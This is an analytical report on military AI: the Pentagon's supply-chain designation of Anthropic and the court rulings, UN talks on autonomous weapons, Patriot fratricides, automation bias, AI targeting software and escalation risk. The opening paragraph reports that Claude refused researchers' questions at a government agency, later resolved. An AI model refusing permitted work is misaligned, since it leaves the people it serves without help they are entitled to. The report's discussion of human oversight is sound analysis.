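Hegseth held that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. In court, the government also pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a real operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

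The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree mainly over who should set the limit. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Anthropic's best argument is that the maker knows better than the buyer where its product fails, and that American law does not yet define how much human judgment a weapon needs. The Pentagon could have ended the dispute without the designation by buying another company's model.

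Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover helping to identify targets if people make the final decisions. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that the American military used one of the company's chatbots to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts split over them. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws and permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation made under it. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" compromises a national security system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI.

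On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no bad intent. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because of the failed negotiations, not the company's public statements, which is hard to reconcile with the California ruling. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

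Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found the reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is suggestive but limited evidence.

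Neither court was deciding whether the Pentagon may use fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic wins, the government will find it harder to punish a supplier that refuses to help with them, but the Pentagon could still build them with another company's software. If the September ruling stands, a supplier's restrictions on use can count as a supply chain risk, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. Other AI companies would then have good reason not to ask for such restrictions.

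### Russia's position

Russia has published much less than the United States about how its armed forces may use AI, and its clearest statements are in its papers for the UN. In its 2024 submission, Russia said that existing humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and doesn't need adapting. It accepted that people should keep control of such weapons but wanted each state to choose the form of control. It rejected the notion of "meaningful human control", saying that it has no basis in law and politicises the talks. In earlier papers, Russia also argued that automated weapons can aim more accurately than people and so hit fewer civilians by mistake.

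Russia still opposes a binding instrument and considers existing law sufficient, according to Kommersant's *WP*. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, 166 states voted in favour, 15 abstained, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*.

In the same submission, Russia recommends that operators monitor autonomous weapons continuously, a stricter position than its voting record suggests. But Russia's definition of these weapons excludes munitions, so the recommendation does not apply to the V2U, which nobody could monitor once it flew without a link. A state that defines the category this narrowly can support strict control while giving up little.

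### The September deletions

The UN expert group's draft was fairly mature by the summer of 2026. In August the Red Cross wrote in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft captured much of the substance of the talks and reflected where governments had converged. France, Germany and 40 other states considered it ready for formal negotiations, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

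On the last day of the session, 4 September, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, The Washington Post reported. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent. The UN had switched off its cameras, and campaigners had to leave the room.

| Provision | After the revision |
|---|---|
| The law requires human control and judgment | Kept |
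| Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Kept |
| Humans review targets that AI has identified before an attack | Removed |
| Weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner | Removed |
| Users take ethical considerations into account | Removed |
| Explainability and traceability | Removed |
| Design and development of the weapons | References removed |
| International law in general | Narrowed to humanitarian law |

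The Post reported the deletions concerning target review, predictability and ethics, and Human Rights Watch described the other deletions, according to IANS. The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it reviewed. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer its questions, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork.

The most important deletion was probably the review of targets. Requiring a person to check every target that AI identified would have stopped drones from both recognising and selecting targets by themselves, which comes close to banning autonomous weapons that use AI. Two countries developing AI for weapons objected, perhaps partly for this reason. They may also have thought that no trained software is fully "predictable", so any unexpected error would put them in breach. That concern would justify setting a tolerable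 error rate, but no such limit replaced the deleted words.

Traceability lets investigators reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something. Its deletion contrasts with a US Senate committee's proposal in June that the Pentagon keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target. In September American diplomats helped to weaken a UN text that had called for something similar.

### The November conference

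The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva for five days in November to decide what to do with the text. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, up from 76 that supported negotiations in September (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

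The talks ended in a compromise before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the two-year mandate is to "develop" an instrument. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews, while the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

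The group can now write rules instead of only discussing what they might contain. But Russia or the United States can use the consensus rule to block a binding protocol in 2028, just as they blocked a mandate to negotiate one in 2026. The size of the majority matters little under that rule, though it would matter in the General Assembly, where 163 states called in October for negotiations on an instrument.

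### The case for a treaty and the case against

Everyone in these talks agrees that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The United States and Russia conclude that no new treaty is necessary, and some attacks support that conclusion. If Russian planners sent a drone to blow up a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, existing law is enough to judge that choice, whatever the software did in the last few seconds.

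The existing rules are less clear when software chooses the target. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, told Al-Monitor that some states see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on states and people, not machines. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find army trucks near a village, and it attacks a market because its developers had trained it with all vehicles in a single class. The commander did not intend to attack civilians, and the developers did not know where he would use the drone. His state may still be responsible, but a court could struggle to convict anyone.

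A treaty could narrow this gap by specifying what the commander must know and which limits he must set. In the two tank-hunting missions, for example, existing law requires feasible precautions but sets no numerical limit on how large an area a drone may search or how long it may search after the last human check. Even a treaty without figures could make each government set such limits and explain them. This seems to be the best argument for new rules, and saying that existing law suffices does not really address it.

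The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless governments prohibit them, Anews reports. A treaty would do less to prevent this, because criminals don't sign treaties and much of the hardware is already sold for civilian use, as the Nvidia computers in Russian drones show. A ban could still discourage companies from selling finished weapons of this kind.

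Verification is the most serious practical difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles and recognise land mines, but the same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an army could change that software within minutes after the inspectors leave. A ban on weapons without any radio link would be easier to check but would also cover old-fashioned missiles that fly to fixed coordinates. States would probably have to rely on records of each attack, which a rule on traceability would have required.

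States that want a treaty could also write one outside the convention, where no country has a veto. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, without the United States or Russia. The ban still reduced the trade in mines and led many armies to give them up. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would face the same problem from the beginning, because several of the countries most likely to obey it expect to fight an army that would ignore it.

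## How human control is lost in practice

A person controls an attack only if they know enough to judge the target, have time to do so, and can stop the weapon. In practice, an operator may see only a symbol on a screen, have only seconds to decide, or have no radio link to a drone that is about to hit a bus. Even an operator who meets all three conditions can lose control by approving whatever the software proposes without checking it. In all of these cases except the one with no radio link, a human is still formally in the loop.

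The best-documented failures predate today's AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot identified targets by programmed criteria rather than with a trained image recogniser, but its crews were prone to trust it too much, like anyone who supervises a machine that is usually right.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into how a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol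 for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The crew's minute to decide may have been part of that time, so both figures could be right.

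The crew also lacked information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that software chose the targets. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of IFF codes it could have used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave the aircrew no warning.

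The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

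American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British findings, because the crew followed rules that left them very little control.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s.

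On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at a battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile, and radar interference had produced a false track. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

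US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in a summary reported by The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile's. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

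The accounts disagree about what the radar detected and whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley had read documents from the boards of inquiry, but he had also warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had some stake in an explanation that proved him right. In both accounts, people could have stopped the attack but didn't. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Central Command decided against any discipline.

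Agreement between several posts is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose two radar posts and a command centre each mistake an aircraft for a missile once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million times. But if interference causes the same error in both radars and the command centre relies on their reports, the chance stays close to 1 in 100.

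### A machine that was usually right

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compares those nine missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. The units hit only about 1 in 20,000 of those flights, but 18 per cent of their engagements were wrong because real targets were so rare, as they also are for a drone looking for army trucks in a city.

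The board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It attributed the shootings to a complex chain of failures, including unreliable IFF, air-defence systems that shared too little data, and a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step.

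By 2003, crews spent long hours watching and had very little practice in questioning the computer's output. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, largely rote drills, did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

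The Army has since accepted that the computer can be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents are a poor guide to how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the many careless approvals that turn out to be correct. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Giving up a right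 answer for an algorithm's wrong one shows automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer when the algorithm is right shows the opposite error, algorithm aversion.

The participants who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People's answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

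If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make them worse supervisors by giving them confidence before they understand where the software fails. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, so other differences between those people could explain part of the pattern.

In a later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately and were less prone to both kinds of error.

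This is encouraging but weak evidence about combat. The researchers invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half took part, in return for a very small course credit. The cadets were students at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military training made the difference. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it couldn't test how attention changes near the end of a long watch.

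Greater accuracy can make human supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its operator catches 80 per cent of those errors, so that 1 per cent of its identifications are uncaught errors. If a better version is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but the operator relaxes and catches only 10 per cent of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.9 per cent, almost as high as before.

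Distrust of an automated system can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same case to support a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Both explanations can be partly right, since a crew may reject correct information because the software presents it badly.

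### Mistakes without AI

Soldiers also misidentify targets without AI, which is the obvious reply to criticism of machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, his men hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. As in the F/A-18 case, several reports agreed and were all wrong.

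The Defense Science Board mentions a similar error from 2003, when an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

These cases show that a machine can be better than a person without being perfect, but they don't establish that any current machine is better in ground combat, which would require comparing error rates on the same scenes. Software errors can also spread further than a tired platoon leader's mistake on one ridge, because a fault in recognition software stays in every drone that uses it until someone finds and corrects it.

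Ramos thinks AI might have prevented his mistake by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but he still wants a person to make the decision. This arrangement depends on the person checking the software's advice, which the Patriot crews had neither the training nor the time to do.

### Software that proposes targets

Commanders face the same problem on a larger scale when software helps find targets for a whole campaign. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to identify possible targets. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

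It is unclear how much human checking the smaller staff gave up. If each group worked 12-hour shifts on 200 targets a day, the 2,000 people would have 120 working hours for each target and the 20 people would have 1.2. Much of the older cell's work was presumably copying, searching and passing on data, and losing that does no harm. But some of the people doing it may have noticed mistakes.

Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is one target every 86 seconds. It would be a mistake to conclude that someone had 86 seconds to check each one. Many teams can work in parallel, and planners may have chosen a large share of the targets before the war began. In general:

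time per target = number of teams × 24 hours / number of targets chosen that day

| Targets chosen during the day | Teams checking them | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 50 | 72 minutes |
| 200 | 1 | 7 minutes |
| 200 | 50 | 6 hours |

The numbers of teams and newly chosen targets are invented, but they show that the same 1,000 strikes could follow either careful review or almost none. The row with 200 targets and one team may be the most relevant if one senior commander has to review every new target. Even if fifty teams spent hours on their targets, a commander working 24 hours a day would have only seven minutes for each.

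Planning strikes in advance gives people more time to check targets, but the information gets older. A warehouse that held ammunition when an analyst checked it may hold food a month later. A second check just before the strike could catch the change, but someone would have to do it during the busiest hours of the war.

How often reviewers catch a bad proposal would be a better measure of control than the number of strikes. Their rejection rate alone isn't enough to measure this, because a low rate could result from good software or careless reviewers. In exercises, the Pentagon could include known mistakes among the proposals and count how many the reviewers find.

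Russia's most widely used command software does a narrower job. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes two programs, Glaz ("Eye") and Groza ("Thunderstorm"). A drone operator puts a crosshair on an object and marks it with one click. Glaz calculates its coordinates, and Groza turns them into firing instructions for artillery. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. The software has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

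A person still finds and selects the target, so the risk of blindly accepting a machine's proposal is lower than with software that suggests targets. But the faster process also leaves less time for somebody to notice that the target is wrong. A senior Russian drone officer says that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day, or one every five minutes. Crews all along the front carry out these strikes, so this figure, like the American one, doesn't show how much checking each target gets.

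Russia also wants AI to advise its commanders. Its military writings describe software that would forecast losses and the speed of an advance and suggest plans, leaving the decision to the commander. Svod, a system meant to give field units a shared picture of the battlefield, was due to begin trials in late 2025. CSIS finds little public information on how much AI Russian command systems use. The military writings are better evidence of what the army intends than of how a tired commander would respond to a recommendation.

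Since 2025 the Russian military has also collected drone video in a database, which links footage to each pilot's personal number so that instructors can follow their results. This makes it harder to invent successes. It could also discourage caution if pilots get credit for hits but not for rightly breaking off an attack. CSIS doesn't explain how the scoring works.

### Weapons that keep learning

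The Russian database also supplies examples for training AI. Developers can retrain a recogniser on them, test the new version and load it onto the next drones. That software stays the same during a mission, whereas a weapon with continual learning would keep adjusting its own weights while in use.

Such a weapon is harder to certify because testers can examine only the version in front of them. Suppose they show a fixed recogniser 3,000 different civilian vehicles and it raises no false alarms. By a common statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate on similar vehicles is below 1 in 1,000. If the weights change during the first night of fighting, that result applies to software the weapon no longer runs. If 100 drones learn separately, testers soon have 100 different programs to test.

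Software that learns in combat also lacks the labels people supply in training, so it may have only its own guesses to learn from. If it labels a delivery van as military and learns from that label, it becomes more likely to make the same mistake with the next van. An enemy could encourage such errors with decoys and camouflage, a danger Homeland Security Newswire also raises.

The article, by Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, discusses Ukraine's reported test of ten autonomous quadcopters and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Areej writes that neither involved AI adapting to battlefield data, and she names no Russian or American weapon that learns this way. She presents such adaptation as the next problem, and recommends limiting where adaptive weapons may operate, monitoring them continuously and having a reliable way to switch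 them off.

### What the remedies cost

Better training has the smallest drawback in combat because it doesn't limit what the weapon can do. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing scenarios with unbriefed surprises. Hawley adds that soldiers need years in the job to become experts, but that the Army keeps moving them to new posts. Even an expert crew would have struggled with the Tornado, though, because training can't make up for missing codes and communications.

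Tighter limits on what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long reduce mistakes even when nobody is watching. The Patriot would have needed criteria fitted to Iraq's missiles, at the risk of missing an unexpected type. A drone would have to search a smaller area on each mission. If each mission covers 4 square kilometres, a commander needs 25 missions to cover 100 square kilometres, with a fresh check before each one, and some of the targets will leave in the meantime.

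A stop command lets people correct a mistake after launch if someone is watching and jamming doesn't block the signal. Designers could instead make the weapon attack only while it keeps receiving permission. That is safer for civilians, but an enemy could then prevent attacks by jamming the signal.

Slower approval can do the most harm, because a defensive weapon may not be able to fire in time. After a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

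A short delay may still be worthwhile. Suppose a crew thinks a track is equally likely to be a missile that would kill ten soldiers or a friendly jet with two people on board. Firing at once would kill 0.5 × 2 = 1 friendly person on average. If waiting 20 seconds would reveal which it is, the delay would prevent that death but make a missile more likely to get through. If *r* is the added chance that a missile gets through, waiting would lead to 0.5 × 10 × *r* = 5*r* more deaths on average, so it is the better choice as long as *r* is below 20 per cent.

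If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes, a crew has only six seconds for each, and even Hawley accepts that the computer must then do most of the work. A battery could keep its automatic mode off until such an attack begins, but someone would have to recognise within seconds that it had begun.

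## How autonomous weapons could start or widen a war

When American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, nobody considered it an act of war. If they had hit a Russian or Chinese aircraft during a crisis, that country's leaders might have seen a deliberate attack and struck back. Autonomous weapons could also make war more likely by fighting each other faster than leaders can intervene, or by making leaders more willing to use force because no crew would be at risk.

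Mistakes and speed could cause inadvertent escalation, in which one side escalates a conflict through actions it did not intend or expect to be escalatory. Lower risk to crews would instead change leaders' deliberate choices. No war seems to have started in any of these ways, so the evidence comes from wargames, surveys and incidents with remotely piloted drones.

### Speed

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a crisis in which two rivals' swarms operate close together. Their argument has four steps:

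1. Both countries keep autonomous weapons within range of each other.
2. Each lets its weapons respond to signs of attack without waiting for a person, because it expects to lose them if they respond more slowly.
3. Something harmless, such as sun glint that the software takes for a rocket flame, makes one side's weapons fire, and the other side's weapons fire back.
4. The exchange grows before any leader can stop it.

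Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, has compared the risk of these weapons escalating a conflict to a stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the military version, a "flash war". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that the market briefly lost about a trillion dollars in the American crash of 6 May 2010. Automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading and the market recovered, but nobody has the authority to suspend a battle between two countries.

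Altmann and Sauer also give a smaller example from April 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Neither program had to be faulty, and weapons could escalate in the same way without a fault. Suppose country A's weapons fire nine shots for every ten fired at them, and country B's fire 13. A's designers could reasonably think that their weapons reduce the firing. But each full exchange multiplies it by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so after ten exchanges it is almost five times as heavy. If B's weapons fired 11 shots for every ten, the factor would be 0.99 and the firing would slowly die out.

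If side A's weapons fire *a* shots for each shot they receive, and side B's fire *b*, the firing grows whenever *a* × *b* is greater than 1. A's engineers can measure *a*, but B keeps *b* secret and can change it overnight. This is why Altmann and Sauer think neither side could test such an encounter beforehand.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that governments would let weapons return fire on their own, in peacetime, near a rival's weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that leaders usually try to keep control of escalation and that armed forces want weapons that work. Horowitz, who also wrote the 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, takes speed seriously but thinks that many predictions of disaster assume governments will act against their own interests.

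Competition could weaken this caution. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. Russia now launches V2U drones that nobody can recall, though it uses them against a country it is already fighting.

A second weakness of the argument is that weapons run out. A hundred drones with one missile each can fire only a hundred missiles, so the exchange ends within a few minutes. Leaders then have hours or days to decide what to do next. Speed alone therefore produces a skirmish, which becomes a war only if people choose to escalate. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the argument doesn't apply when only one side has such weapons.

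A skirmish may leave one side so exposed that its leaders feel they have to strike before they lose more. Horowitz said in NTI's *Risky Business* that a side fighting at machine speed can win a conflict sooner but can also lose it sooner. In his 2026 article, he adds that leaders who fear a very fast defeat may let local commanders use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch missiles as soon as they get a warning. People deciding under such pressure also tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgments.

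Faster machines could also give leaders more time. If software recognises a missile launch a minute sooner, the president has another minute to think. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that machine-speed fighting could cause unintended escalation, but that autonomous systems could also reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide if armed forces use them properly. The danger of speed depends largely on whether the machine is used to warn of attacks or to fire weapons.

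Some evidence that autonomous weapons could widen a conflict comes from a wargame, an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used that choice to show resolve. This is worrying because giving systems more autonomy to look determined also makes an accident harder to stop. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that the opponent wants to back down.

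This was one exploratory game, so it shows that players can escalate unintentionally in this way, but it doesn't measure how often real officers would. The players and designers also had to imagine how future weapons would behave. If the designers assumed that autonomous weapons respond instantly and forcefully, the game would tend to produce the escalation they were worried about.

### Error

A mistaken attack can start a war even if it happens slowly. The argument is that autonomous weapons will sometimes attack targets nobody intended, the victim's leaders will think someone ordered the attack, and they will retaliate against a country that believes it did nothing wrong.

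It is easy to show that mistakes become likely when encounters are common. If *p* is the chance of a false attack in one encounter and *n* is the number of encounters, the chance of at least one false attack is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an invented *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent in 100 encounters, 63 per cent in 1,000 and 95 per cent in 3,000. Twenty patrol drones that each meet a rival's ship or aircraft once a day would reach 1,000 encounters in 50 days.

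The formula assumes that the encounters are independent, which is doubtful when every drone runs the same software. Suppose the software fails only in an unusual kind of glare, which occurs on one day in 100, and that each encounter on such a day has a 10 per cent chance of a false attack. The average chance per encounter is still 0.1 per cent. With ten encounters a day for 100 days, the chance of at least one false attack falls from 63 to 48 per cent. But a day with one false attack has a 40 per cent chance of a second, compared with less than half a per cent if the errors were independent. Two or three false attacks on the same day are more likely than a single one to look as if they were ordered.

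Even then, several more things have to happen before there is a war. The figures below are invented, and each is the chance of a step if the steps above it have happened:

| After one false attack | Quiet period | Acute crisis |
|---|---|---|
| It kills someone | 50% | 50% |
| The victim's leaders think it was deliberate | 40% | 80% |
| They strike back | 50% | 80% |
| The fighting grows into a war | 20% | 50% |
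| Chance that all four happen | 2% | 16% |

A thousand encounters produce one false attack on average. The chance of at least one false attack is then 63 per cent, but the chance of war in a quiet period may be only about 2 per cent. In a crisis, the same software is eight times as likely to start a war, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate, because people interpret them differently. Governments are also likely to send more drones to watch each other in a crisis, which increases the number of encounters when each mistake is more likely to lead to war.

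History gives some reason to think that the later steps often don't happen. Iran did not go to war with the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting Iraq, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a stronger country would do.

Victims also have good reason to doubt a government that apologizes and blames a drone malfunction, because a government that ordered the attack and wanted to avoid the consequences would also call it an accident. Grounding the drones and handing over their records would be more convincing, since an attacker would be reluctant to do either.

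Autonomy may occasionally make it easier to stay out of a war. If an autonomous weapon attacks a country whose leaders don't want to fight, they can publicly blame a software failure instead of retaliating. But an aggressor can also use that explanation to excuse a deliberate attack, and after this has worked a few times, leaders may stop believing it even when it is true.

### Cost

Leaders, particularly in democracies, lose political support when their own soldiers die. Uncrewed weapons greatly reduce that risk, so leaders may order attacks or patrols that they would otherwise have refused. If they use force more often, there are more chances for a war to start.

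Altmann and Sauer add that autonomous drones may be cheap, and that large swarms are hard to defend against. They think this combination gives a country a strong incentive to attack first. They concede that no part of it is entirely new, and that armed forces don't necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap.

Most of this applies equally to remotely piloted drones. Autonomy makes the effect stronger because a country no longer needs a pilot for each drone, and because drones that don't transmit are harder to detect before a surprise attack. If the drones kill people, the victims' government has as much reason to retaliate as if a crewed bomber had killed them.

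One objection is that a government also has less to avenge when it loses a drone. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) calls this "remote-controlled restraint". According to an earlier version of its abstract, drones make countries use force more often but help keep crises from growing.

Which effect matters more depends on their sizes:

expected retaliatory strikes = number of aircraft lost × chance that a loss leads to a strike

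Suppose a country would lose two crewed aircraft in ten years of patrols, and each loss has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a strike. The expected number of strikes is then 0.6. If each drone loss has only a 5 per cent chance of leading to a strike, the country can lose up to 12 drones before the expected number exceeds 0.6. It might reach 12 losses quickly, because it would fly more drones and its rivals would be more willing to shoot at them. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack an opponent's drones.

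### Seven teams and a missing aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested his idea by randomly dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

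None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and displays of force, and one participant said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

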